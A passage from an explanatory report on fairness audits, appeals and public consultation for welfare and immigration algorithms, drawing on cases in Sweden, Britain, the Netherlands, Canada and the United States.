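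The result for women is the hardest to defend, because women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. Whether the result for people with a foreign background is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Flags against them were right 1.2 times as often as flags against people with a Swedish background, so investigators had somewhat more reason to trust those flags. Yet among parents who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those with a Swedish background.

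A program's flags can be equally reliable for two groups and still put blameless people in one group at greater risk when the groups make mistakes at different rates. Suppose 10% of one group of 10,000 people have made a mistake and 20% of another group of the same size. The program flags 100 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and half of the flags in each group are right. It has then wrongly flagged 50 of the 9,000 blameless people in the first group and 100 of the 8,000 in the second, so a blameless person in the second group is 2.25 times as likely to be flagged. An agency that wants to use its investigators efficiently will care about the reliability of the flags, but a blameless claimant will care about the risk of being flagged.

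The absolute risk was small because the model selected about one in 190 of the 977,730 applicants. Even with a threefold difference between groups, it did not select most blameless parents in any group. The audit also used old data, and the agency did not disclose the model itself, so the journalists could not find out what caused the differences.

The agency did not dispute the analysis but argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That would be true only if the investigation itself did no harm and investigators corrected the model's mistakes equally well for every group. The agency's own fairness check is lenient. In its first step, a group fails only if its share of the people selected is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Women made up about 56%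 of the random sample, so they could have made up three-quarters of those selected without failing this step. The agency has since suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened, Computer Weekly reports.

### The Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit wait five weeks for their first payment. They can ask for an advance, which they must repay. DWP uses a model to predict which requests are fraudulent and sends those with the highest scores to an employee, who approves or refuses them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups in the year to March 2025:

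| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that staff refused a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Of the groups in the table, people aged 55 to 65 fared worst, since the model referred them nearly three times as often and staff were much less likely to find a reason to refuse them. The disparity was even greater for claimants aged 66 and over, whom the model was about 49 times as likely to refer as people aged 35 to 44. Staff also refused an even smaller share of those requests. However, this group made up only 0.1% of the data, so its figures are uncertain. The model did not single out every group that one might expect to be vulnerable, as it referred people who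 reported an illness only about a third as often as others. An earlier analysis, from February 2024, had found significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including disability, as reported in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. But a disparity can also favour a group, as the later figures for illness show.

Staff refused referred requests from non-UK and UK nationals at about the same rate. DWP treats a refusal as proof that the flag was correct, but this is a weak test because wrongly refusing an honest applicant also makes the model look more accurate. DWP reduces the risk of automation bias by not telling staff that the model made the referral and by mixing in requests it considers low-risk. But staff could be stricter with non-UK nationals for reasons of their own, and the refusal rate would then make the model look fairer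 than it is.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that DWP satisfied the watchdog that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor. The watchdog based this conclusion on classified information, so outsiders cannot check it. Even if the conclusion is right, a model that does not use nationality can still refer foreigners more often by using information that correlates with nationality, such as a short history at a British address.

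DWP could not test for differences by race or sex, because too few of the high-risk applicants had answered its optional equality questions. According to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), Amnesty International argued that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected group. The minister gave no breakdown and replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The next month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews.

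### What happens after a wrong flag

When staff approve an advance that the model flagged, the applicant typically gets the money one day later than someone no fraud check picked out. A refusal is more serious, because the applicant may have to live for five weeks on whatever they have. Staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years. DWP has pointed out that refused applicants can apply again, but that helps only those who know they can and have better evidence to provide.

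People with little money can lose more from the same decision. Nearly a third of Universal Credit households are repaying an advance, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026). These repayments are deducted from their benefit, so they have less left to cope with a mistaken cut.

Checks can also do harm when the payment stays the same. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a woman whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly, despite knowing of her history of suicidal thoughts. One person's account cannot show how common this is, and a model may have played no part in selecting her. But it shows why an agency should not assume that a review is harmless to an honest claimant.

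People can contest a wrong decision only if they know about it. Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that government-backed auditors found people in Rotterdam could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. In an older case at Sweden's public employment service, officials noticed a fault only because a system failed to produce letters they expected. Wills reports in *Sweden* that 10% to 15% of the system's decisions were probably wrong, and that it was unclear whether the agency could identify them. A claimant who never gets a letter may not realise there is a decision to appeal.

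People who do get a letter may be unable to read it or to use the website where they must reply. Others may be afraid to object. A migrant whose residence permit is due for renewal might pay a debt she does not owe to avoid a dispute with the government. These barriers would lower the share of wrongful decisions that appeals correct, but none of the three audits measured what happened on appeal, so the 50% and 20% in the opening example are assumptions. An agency that sees few appeals from a group cannot tell from that number alone whether its decisions are right or people have given up.

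Interviews can help explain such silences. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the Targeted Case Review scheme, reports interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. A study of that size can identify obstacles but can't measure how many claimants each one stops.

### Would people decide more fairly?

A program that harms some groups more may still be better than what it replaced. Rotterdam also investigated people because of anonymous tips and ran themed checks on whole groups, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Neither method is obviously fairer than a score, and both are harder to audit. Journalists could test the model for bias by changing everyone's gender in a dataset and running it again, but nobody can test whether a neighbour would still have reported a woman if she had been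 a man.

Human checks can also be slow, and delay hurts poor people most. Before the advances model, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a face-to-face meeting, according to Trendall. Now DWP typically pays applicants on the same day if none of its fraud checks flags them. Much of the faster payment may come from online applications rather than the model, which directly saved less than £5 million in three years.

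A more accurate program can reduce the number of wrong flags even in the group it treats worse. DWP reports that its model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. Suppose staff would refuse 5% of randomly chosen requests as fraudulent, and that 10% of applicants are foreign. Staff would have to check 2,000 random requests to find 100 fraudulent ones, and about 190 of the 2,000 would come from honest foreign applicants. With the model, they would have to check only about 690. Even if the model were 2.27 times as likely to flag foreign applicants, about 120 of those requests would come from honest foreign applicants. The inequality would be greater, but about 70 fewer honest foreign applicants would have to wait for a check.

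This advantage disappears if the agency uses the better program to catch more fraud instead of checking fewer people. If the program chose 2,000 requests to check, staff would find about 290 fraudulent ones, but would also check about 340 honest foreign applicants, far more than under random selection. Whether the program helps or harms this group therefore depends on how many checks the agency makes.

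Automation could also help people claim money they are missing. The National Audit Office estimates that official errors led to underpayments of £1.2 billion in 2025–26, and that claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion through their own mistakes. A program that compares records to find overpayments could look for underpayments too. These sums are potential gains, and they don't show that automation has recovered any of the money. Early checks can also prevent some of the debt that DWP says overpayments can cause, because a mistake found after a month will leave a smaller bill than one found after two years.

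### How to compare a system with unaided officials

To find out whether a system makes a group worse off, an agency would need to compare it with what it would use instead. It could assign cases at random, so that some officials decide with the system's output and others without it. In the Colorado child-protection trial, researchers similarly hid the risk score for randomly chosen families.

The agency would then need reliable answers to check the decisions against. It could get them from the same kind of blind second decisions used to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but the sample would have to include cases the program never flagged, or the agency would miss omission errors. It would also need to follow the cases until the appeal deadline had passed, and record delays and lost income as well as the final decision.

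The results should include the number of wrongful decisions that stand per 10,000 people in each group, not just the ratio between groups. Suppose unaided officials leave 100 wrongful decisions standing in group A and 250 in group B, while officials using the program leave 50 and 224. The ratio rises from 2.5 to about 4.5, but both groups are better off. If the program instead left 50 and 300, group B would be worse off even though group A had benefited.

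Such trials are difficult to run for small groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in group B's rate from 2.24% to 1.5%, the agency would need about 5,300 group B members in each arm of the trial. A large national agency could find that many people in a broad group such as non-UK nationals. A city could not find that many deaf claimants who speak little of the local language, even though they may be among the people least able to get a mistake corrected.

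## What does consultation reveal that testing misses?

Consultation means asking affected people or their representatives about a system in a way that lets their answers change it. A city with too few deaf claimants for a trial can still ask them what happens when its software cuts their benefit. One argument for consultation is that it uncovers harms that tests miss. If so, an agency that consults nobody will underestimate the damage its system does, however carefully it tests.

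A test measures only the harms and groups that someone thought to record. For example, DWP lacked the data to check its advances model for racial differences. If an agency records when it paid a claim but not how the claimant managed until then, its files won't show that she pawned her laptop.

Reviewers who defer to a program make few corrections, so the agency's own figures show few mistakes. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 debt flags, 300 of them wrong. Reviewers in the first office cancel 30 of the wrong flags, and 27 of the other 270 people win appeals, so the office records 57 mistakes. Reviewers in the second cancel 240, and six of the other 60 people win appeals, so it records 246. The first office leaves 243 people with a false debt and the second leaves 54, yet the first office's program appears more accurate because fewer of its mistakes were recorded.

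An outsider might notice that reviewers in the first office override only 3% of flags. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether human oversight is nominal. But a low rate could also mean that the program is accurate.

Affected people know about harms that leave no record. A woman who stopped claiming a benefit after a false accusation knows why she stopped, but the agency's database shows only that she made no further claims.

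The case for consultation depends on whether affected people know things that are missing from the files or that officials would misread. Reviewers' deference to automated decisions does not by itself justify consultation, because blind second decisions on a sample of files could expose many of the first office's false debts.

Two other arguments for consultation do not depend on it revealing anything that testing misses. One is that people have a right to be heard about decisions that shape their lives. The other is that people will more readily accept a system if they had a say in it. They might accept a harmful system for the same reason, so acceptance is poor evidence that a consultation has found the harms.

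Researchers studying automation bias rarely consult the people being judged. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional using the system. Experiments with pathologists or recruiters can show how often they accept wrong advice, but not what happens to the patient or applicant afterwards. Studies that include the views of affected people are mostly small, and most are based on research interviews rather than official consultations.

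### People who avoid services

The clearest example of an unrecorded harm comes from an American county with too little housing for its homeless population. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked 21 people about the algorithm that helps the county decide who gets housing first, in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*. Twelve had experienced homelessness, five worked for non-profit services and four for the county.

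The algorithm uses county records to predict what will happen to a person who stays homeless for another year. It estimates how likely they are to visit an emergency room more than four times, have a publicly funded psychiatric hospital stay or go to jail. It then gives them a score from 1 to 10, and higher scores mean higher priority.

The researchers explained the algorithm with eight short comic strips, each about one design choice, such as what to predict or which data to use. Participants said what they would do before they saw what the county had done. This let people with no technical training criticise specific choices.

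Several participants objected that the algorithm would miss people who avoid public services. One formerly homeless man had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times. A county worker said "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need", and that someone who stops visiting the emergency room after moving into a tent may be sicker than before. Participants also said free clinics and street medical teams do not track people's medical records. Others pointed out the opposite problem, that some people go to the emergency room just to get out of the cold.

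An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this fault. Suppose two equally ill people spend a year on the street, and one visits the emergency room eight times while the other never goes. If the algorithm scored the first person 9 and the second 2, an engineer comparing the scores with hospital records would conclude that both predictions were right. The mistake was to treat hospital visits as a measure of need, and more hospital records would not expose it.

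The county partly guards against wrong scores by letting workers use a questionnaire instead if a person's records cover less than 90 days, or if they think the score is wrong. But one worker said "we're really not supposed to do that". Workers can also make a special request, and a worker described making one for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. Partly because the county discouraged workers from making corrections, its data would not show mistakes that they could see.

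Before the county adopted the algorithm, service providers could discuss changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year. Participants in a study by Kuo and colleagues said these discussions then stopped. A county worker doubted that homeless people could give useful feedback on the algorithm. The study shows that this doubt was misplaced, because participants identified a flaw in what the algorithm predicts.

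The study cannot show how many people get scores that are too low. The researchers recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so they probably missed many of the people who avoid services most. Much of the evidence about those people came from others who knew them. The county could test the claim by having outreach teams assess a random sample of people sleeping outside and comparing the results with their scores. The interviews gave the county a reason to run this test, which it might not otherwise have considered.

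### Parents afraid to ask for help

Fear of an agency can also keep families out of its records. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops about the risk scores that American child-protection agencies use. The 35 participants included 14 parents who had been through the child-protection system, as well as caseworkers and lawyers.

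One mother said that after she called a domestic violence hotline, child-protection workers investigated her and removed her child. Another parent said that communities "hide in their struggles" instead of asking for support. A risk model that counts a family's use of public services against them could make parents more afraid to use those services. The agency would then see fewer requests for help, which it could easily mistake for less need.

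Workshop participants also said that workers would fear blame for disagreeing with a score, especially if a child later died. This may explain why Allegheny County's hotline workers often accepted scores that were too high. The participants were not explaining their own decisions in Allegheny, so this remains a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by interviewing the hotline workers.

Participants had less basis for predicting a model's overall effects. A mother who can describe what an investigation did to her family still cannot tell from her own case whether a score makes investigations more common across a county. Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would improve outcomes and five agreed. Many expected the models to reinforce racism. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that audits of such systems have found worse outcomes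 for families and greater racial bias. But the Colorado trial found fewer injuries among children whose teams could see a score, and possibly a smaller racial gap.

Affected people also disagree with one another. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms. Even in the more critical workshops, a few people thought a model might reduce caseworkers' biases, and some wanted agencies to use models to offer families help.

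The answers depend on whom researchers ask. Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents that also trained advocates. They excluded anyone under 18 and spoke to few people who had been in foster care as children. Parents know best how an unnecessary investigation harms a family, but a child whom the agency failed to protect would describe a different mistake.

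### The cost of waiting

Molnar and Gill (2018) raised similar concerns about immigration before much of the technology was in use. In *Bots at the Gate*, a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and International Human Rights Program, they warned that officials might assume without good reason that software was scientific and fair. Immigration applicants have weak legal protections, and a mistake can separate a family or send a refugee back to persecution. The report called for a task force of officials, academics and civil society.

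The report relied mainly on public documents and legal analysis, so it identifies risks rather than measuring harm. When it came out, Gill and Molnar were still waiting for answers to 27 requests for government records.

Canada now publishes impact assessments, which describe whom a system may harm and how. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the assessment of a program that sorts visitor visa applications with posts from five Reddit forums. The program can find an applicant eligible in simple cases, but only an officer can refuse a visa. The government judged that the program would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms.

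Applicants wrote a lot about waiting. In one thread, they discussed a rise in the official processing time from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused a visa wanted them with her when the baby arrived in November. Another applicant had a job offer that would not stay open for long. If the woman's parents received a visa in January, the government could count that as a correct decision even though they would have missed the birth.

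The department already knew how long people waited and published the figures. The applicants explained how the delay harmed them. The assessment form gave officials little room to describe such harm, as only nine of its 65 questions about risk called for a long answer. The government had consulted immigration lawyers, academics and the privacy commissioner. The assessment mentioned tests for gender bias but included little about nationality, which applicants often suspected affected their chances.

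These posts cannot show that the program caused the delays. It may have shortened the wait for simple applications while complex ones took as long as before. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas. Applicants' theories about the program may also be wrong. Das and colleagues warn that people who act on such theories may misrepresent their circumstances, which could lead to more checks and longer waits for others.

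### Can other people guess what claimants want?

An agency can count delays and mistakes by testing a system, but it can't learn from the test how many extra mistakes a faster decision is worth. Officials might try to judge this by imagining themselves as claimants. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three experiments on how well people do this, with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

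In the first two experiments, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more applications. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants tried to answer as non-claimants would, and non-claimants as claimants would.

| | United States | Britain |
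|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Wait for a public servant's decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time saved by the AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks |
| Extra false rejections by the AI | 5% to 30% | 0% to 20% |
| Extra false rejections people would accept to save a week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much less willing claimants were to use the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
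| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |

In the British experiment, participants earned three pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average, up to 60 pence in total. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness, and knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits in the past made no detectable difference.

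American non-claimants seem to have largely assumed that claimants shared their views. They were 5.9 points more willing than claimants to use the AI and overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, so their guesses were close to their own answers. British non-claimants allowed for only about 1.5 points of the real 5.7-point gap. British claimants estimated non-claimants' views almost perfectly, but American claimants' average error was only slightly smaller than that of non-claimants. The evidence that claimants understand the other group better therefore comes mainly from Britain.

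All of these differences are small. When the AI and the public servant performed equally well, the gap between the British groups was about a fifth of the standard deviation of 28.7 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing to use the AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. But claimants were less willing on average in all 56 combinations of speed and accuracy. An agency that surveyed the whole public would therefore slightly overestimate claimants' willingness to use AI, because claimants are a minority.

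In the third experiment, claimants cared only about half as much as non-claimants about speed, but they were also slightly less bothered by large losses of accuracy. The experiment asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs, with no human option. Halving the waiting time made claimants 11 percentage points more likely to choose a program and non-claimants 19 points more likely. The largest increase in false rejections made claimants 58 points less likely to choose a program and non-claimants 64 points less likely.

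Claimants' dislike of AI in the first two experiments may therefore have little to do with fear of extra mistakes. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants do not recognise, but the researchers did not ask what those were. In the third experiment, both groups misjudged how much the other cared about accuracy. Claimants underestimated it by 8.0 percentage points, and non-claimants overestimated it by 4.9. Speed was the only factor on which claimants judged the other group more accurately than non-claimants did.

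Some participants in the British experiment were also told that claimants could appeal to a human. The Max Planck Society's press release about the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), reports that the option to appeal slightly increased trust. In the paper, it had no statistically significant effect on people's preferences.

These experiments measured preferences and did not uncover hidden harms. They give agencies a reason to ask claimants what they want instead of guessing, but agencies could do that with a well-designed survey. To learn why claimants dislike a system, an agency would need to ask open-ended questions.

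### Can professionals speak for claimants?

An agency might instead consult people whose jobs involve dealing with claimants' problems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports on such a consultation in a Dutch city that uses a program called Avola. Avola applies the written rules on benefits to a claimant's details and advises caseworkers whether the claimant is eligible. In its public register of algorithms, the city describes Avola's data, states that caseworkers have the final say and confirms that it has assessed the risks.

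Eight people took part in the study: four city employees, two ombudsman staff and two people from civil-society organisations. Six of them worked on a large printed map of the system, adding people and procedures missing from the register and marking anything they did not understand.

The researchers then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for failures of control as well as broken parts. They started with a loss to prevent, such as the wrongful refusal of a benefit, and mapped who controls each part of the process and what information they receive. They then looked for points where a wrong or missing action could allow the loss, and described how that might happen.

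A member of the ombudsman's staff raised the possibility that Avola might use outdated personal data. In that scenario, the caseworker trusts the program because it applies the law, and an eligible person loses the benefit. A civil-society participant added that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time and have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check, whenever they depart from Avola's advice. That would discourage overrides, but the suggestion came from an outsider, and no caseworker took part who could have confirmed it.

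Participants' questions led to the most concrete discovery, which was a gap in the city's own testing rather than a harm that testing had missed. They wanted to know what the city's risk assessments had found, since the register showed only that the assessments existed. The researchers had access to one, in which the city described Avola's errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city did not track error rates, and it may never have looked for patterns across complaints.

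de Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. That is a low bar, because the register was short, and a safety engineer familiar with automation bias might have predicted several of the hazards without a workshop. The study also did not show that Avola had wrongly refused anyone.

No claimants took part. The researchers chose professionals partly because people who realise that a system has harmed them often need expert help to prove it. But the ombudsman staff felt the map had little to do with their work, and one described the meeting between citizen and caseworker as "the only human connection" on it. Although the participants could spot gaps in the city's paperwork, they could not describe from experience losing a benefit because of Avola.

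### Could other methods find the same harms?

An agency can also look for harm through subgroup audits, which compare results between groups, and through appeals and complaints. The table compares how these methods would probably deal with four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Subgroup audit | Appeals | Complaints | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program flags women more often than men who make as many mistakes | Finds it, if the agency records sex | Unlikely to find it | Unlikely to find it | May raise a suspicion |
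| A claimant pays a false debt without protest | Finds it, if staff decide a sample of files again | Miss it | Miss it | May find it |
| An ill person who avoids hospitals gets a low housing score | Misses it, if the test relies on hospital records | Unlikely to find it | Unlikely to find it | Can find it |
| A correct decision comes too late | Finds the delay but not its cost | Usually miss it | Can find it | Can find it |

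Audits find patterns that nobody can see from a single case. A Swedish mother whom the parental benefit model selected for a check could not have known that it selected blameless women more often than blameless men. If the agency had relied on interviews, it might have learned that the checks were stressful but not that they fell unfairly on women.

An audit can also confirm what critics suspect. The Max Planck Society describes Smart Check, an Amsterdam program that looked for possible welfare fraud and disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents. The city suspended it after criticism from advocacy groups and researchers, and a later evaluation confirmed serious shortcomings.

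A good result in a subgroup audit can hide harm to individuals. A participant in the child-welfare workshops, a doctoral student who studied public algorithms, warned that racial disparities could shrink even as individual families suffered more. For example, if a program went from wrongly flagging 100 people in one group and 200 in another to wrongly flagging 250 in each, it would pass a test of equality while harming more people in both groups.

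Appeals produce more detailed evidence about a single decision. A claimant can submit a payslip, and a tribunal can require the agency to justify its figure and cancel the debt. Legal challenges can also expose the system behind the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 challenges to benefits systems and records how much evidence the challengers could see. Challengers in Idaho and Arkansas got full access and succeeded, while those in Indiana got none and lost. But California reversed mass lockouts from its benefits even though the challengers had no access.

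Appeals miss people who never learn of a decision or are afraid to object, and they come too late for others. Molnar and Gill describe how Britain deported more than 7,000 foreign students after voice-recognition software suggested that someone else had taken their English tests. Human checks found the software wrong in over 20% of cases. If that rate applied to everyone deported, more than 1,400 students were falsely accused, and they would have had to contest the accusation from abroad.

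Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss a fault in the system. Molnar and Gill mention a tool that American immigration authorities used to recommend detaining or releasing people. After a change in 2017, it could recommend only detention. A judge who reviewed individual cases might have found many of those detentions reasonable without noticing that the tool never recommended release.

Complaints can reveal problems that an appeal cannot address, such as a long delay or an incomprehensible letter. Complaining is easier than appealing, but people face many of the same barriers. An agency that handles each complaint separately may apologise to 50 people without recognising that the same software fault affected them all.

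Ombudsmen can connect such cases and demand documents from the agency. The Dutch national ombudsman's criticism came more than three years before the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the families harmed. Ombudsmen also depend on the records an agency keeps. In the Avola study, the city's assessment mentioned "legal tests" of the program but did not describe them, so an ombudsman could not have used the assessment to check whether the program applied the law correctly.

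Consultation is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how common a harm is. Twelve people with experience of homelessness can explain why hospital visits are a poor measure of need, but even 1,200 might not notice a twofold difference in error rates between two groups. It is still uncertain how much consultation adds to a good audit, because none of these studies used both on the same system and compared the harms each method found. Researchers could do this by having auditors and affected people examine the same system separately, then checking which reported harms were real and which only one group had found.

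## How is consultation done, and when does it fail?

A consultation can reveal a hidden harm only if the agency asks people who know about it, and someone must then act on their answers to prevent it. Whether these things happen depends largely on choices the agency makes before the first meeting.

Suppose an agency pays disability benefits to 100,000 people and plans to use a tool that it expects will flag 5,000 claims a year for review. Flagged claimants will get a letter asking for new medical evidence within four weeks, and a caseworker will then decide whether their payments continue. So far the agency has listed two possible harms: stopping a benefit wrongly, and doing so more often to some groups than to others.

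### When to start

The agency should consult claimants while it can still decide against the tool. Claimants might suggest that the agency stop reviewing people whose conditions will never improve, which could save more work than the tool would. Once the agency has signed a contract, claimants can do little more than improve the wording of the letter.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research projects that involved outsiders in designing an AI system. Only eight let them shape the system's purpose, and none let them rule out AI. The lack of such cases partly reflects how the researchers chose the projects, since a team that participants had persuaded not to use AI would probably not have published an AI project. But practitioners also said in interviews that they could often discuss how an organisation would use AI, though not whether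 it would.

An agency can also steer advice away from whether a system is needed by the questions it asks. The Dutch city of Amersfoort consulted its digital ethics panel about an AI assistant that would write up social care teams' conversations with clients. Klankbordgroep Digitale Ethiek's *Inzet AI-assistent voor gespreksverslaglegging wijkteams Amersfoort* (2025) lists the city's three questions. The first was how to give residents enough trust to consent, the second was about unwanted effects, and the third was about what later evaluations should study. The panel could raise objections under the second question, but none of the three was about whether the teams needed the assistant.

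### Whom to ask

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined. One interviewee admitted starting with "the people we could easily contact" and leaving out those the project was meant to help.

The disability agency can most easily contact charity members and claimants who answer emails. To reach people who avoid the agency, it could ask food banks and community nurses to pass on invitations, and write to people who stopped claiming after an earlier review. It should also offer phone calls and home visits, because some people cannot sit up through a two-hour meeting.

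*DisaBench* (2026), a framework for testing how language models treat disabled people, drew on hour-long online workshops with participants recruited through a disability employee network. They identified harms well beyond bias, such as a model telling people to mask their disability. Recruiting through an employee network is convenient, but it leaves out people who are too ill to work, and a benefit review is likely to matter most to them.

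Many teams consult stand-ins instead of the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found teams using teachers to stand in for children and actors to stand in for patients. A welfare adviser is a better stand-in than an actor because she has read hundreds of the agency's letters and knows which problems are common, but she knows little about claimants who never seek advice. The agency should ask both advisers and claimants, and record who said what.

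### What to show and ask

People cannot comment on a design choice unless someone explains how it would affect them. The agency could show claimants the letter and a sample of the caseworker's screen. If the screen showed "answers inconsistent with last year's form", a woman with multiple sclerosis could explain that she filled in one form during a good month and the other during a relapse. A caseworker who trusted the tool might otherwise have taken the flag as a sign of dishonesty.

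If the agency asks claimants whether the tool is fair, it will mostly get general opinions, so it will learn more by asking "What happens to you in the weeks after a letter arrives?" One claimant might say that her doctor's next free appointment is in six weeks, two weeks after the deadline. A man with depression might say that he leaves official envelopes unopened for a month. Another claimant might cancel her carer because she doesn't know whether she can pay her next month, and another might give up the short walks her doctor recommended in case an investigator sees her. The last two are harmed even if the agency never stops their benefit.

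These answers would also change how the agency measures the tool. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 flagged claimants are entitled to everything they receive, and one in ten of them misses the deadline. The agency stops 450 payments and records "no response". If it counts those cases as correct flags, 19% of the tool's flags will appear correct, when the true figure is 10%.

The agency could then redesign the review. It could request medical records itself, with the claimant's consent, and keep paying until a caseworker has decided. It might also flag fewer people. Suppose the current threshold produces 5,000 flags and finds 500 overpayments, while a stricter one would produce 2,000 flags and find 350. The extra 3,000 reviews would find 150 overpayments and put 2,850 entitled people through the process, or 19 for each overpayment. That might seem worthwhile to the agency if it assumes a review does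 an honest claimant no harm, but much less so once it has heard about the cancelled carer.

The agency should ask about several stages of the process, because people think of different harms at each. In *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from biased AI, 6 of 19 answers about bias in the algorithm mentioned extra work for applicants, compared with 1 of 18 answers about bias in its deployment.

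### Payment and protection

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, argue that participation is work and that organisations should offer to pay for it. They mainly discuss people whose labour and data improve AI products, but the argument also applies to a claimant in a meeting where everyone else is on a salary. However, a benefits office may count the payment as income, so the agency should settle in writing how it will be treated before inviting anyone.

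Claimants may also worry that the agency will treat their attendance as evidence that they can work. An outside organisation could recruit them and pass on their answers without their names. In *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government*, a submission to the Australian government, Sacher and Santow (2025) recommend that feedback channels offer anonymity. Removing names may not be enough in a small town, where a remark about being deafblind could identify the speaker.

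### Recording and answering objections

Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that agencies lose the most important objections when they write them down, which they call the "legibility trap". An agency decides in advance which categories it will record, such as attendance or comments on data security, and the objection that the agency should not build the system at all fits none of them.

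Pandey and Saxena base their argument on 22 documents about three American systems, including Allegheny County's child-protection tool. In its published answers to common questions, the county says it sought input through "six project-specific meetings" but does not report any opposition to scoring families. The participants named in an evaluation were staff, service providers, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no affected families among the participants in any of the documents.

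The disability agency could avoid this by publishing each objection with its answer, including objections to the whole project:

| What claimants said | Agency's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors cannot supply evidence in four weeks | Accepted | The agency requests the records and keeps paying |
| Forms differ because some conditions fluctuate | Partly accepted | The tool ignores such differences for listed conditions |
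| Reviews of lifelong conditions are pointless | Accepted | The tool excludes these claims |
| The agency should not score disabled people | Rejected by the project team | An elected committee decides and publishes its reasons |

The last row goes to a committee because a team that has spent two years on a tool is badly placed to judge whether it should exist. The agency can also agree in advance on when to stop the tool once it is running. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends such "pause triggers". The agency might promise to suspend reviews if more than 2% of entitled claimants lose payments for missing a deadline, compared with the 10% who did in the example.

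### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of this and still ended up in a dispute with the people it consulted. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice at the time, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

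The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and how many addresses they had on file. Engineers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

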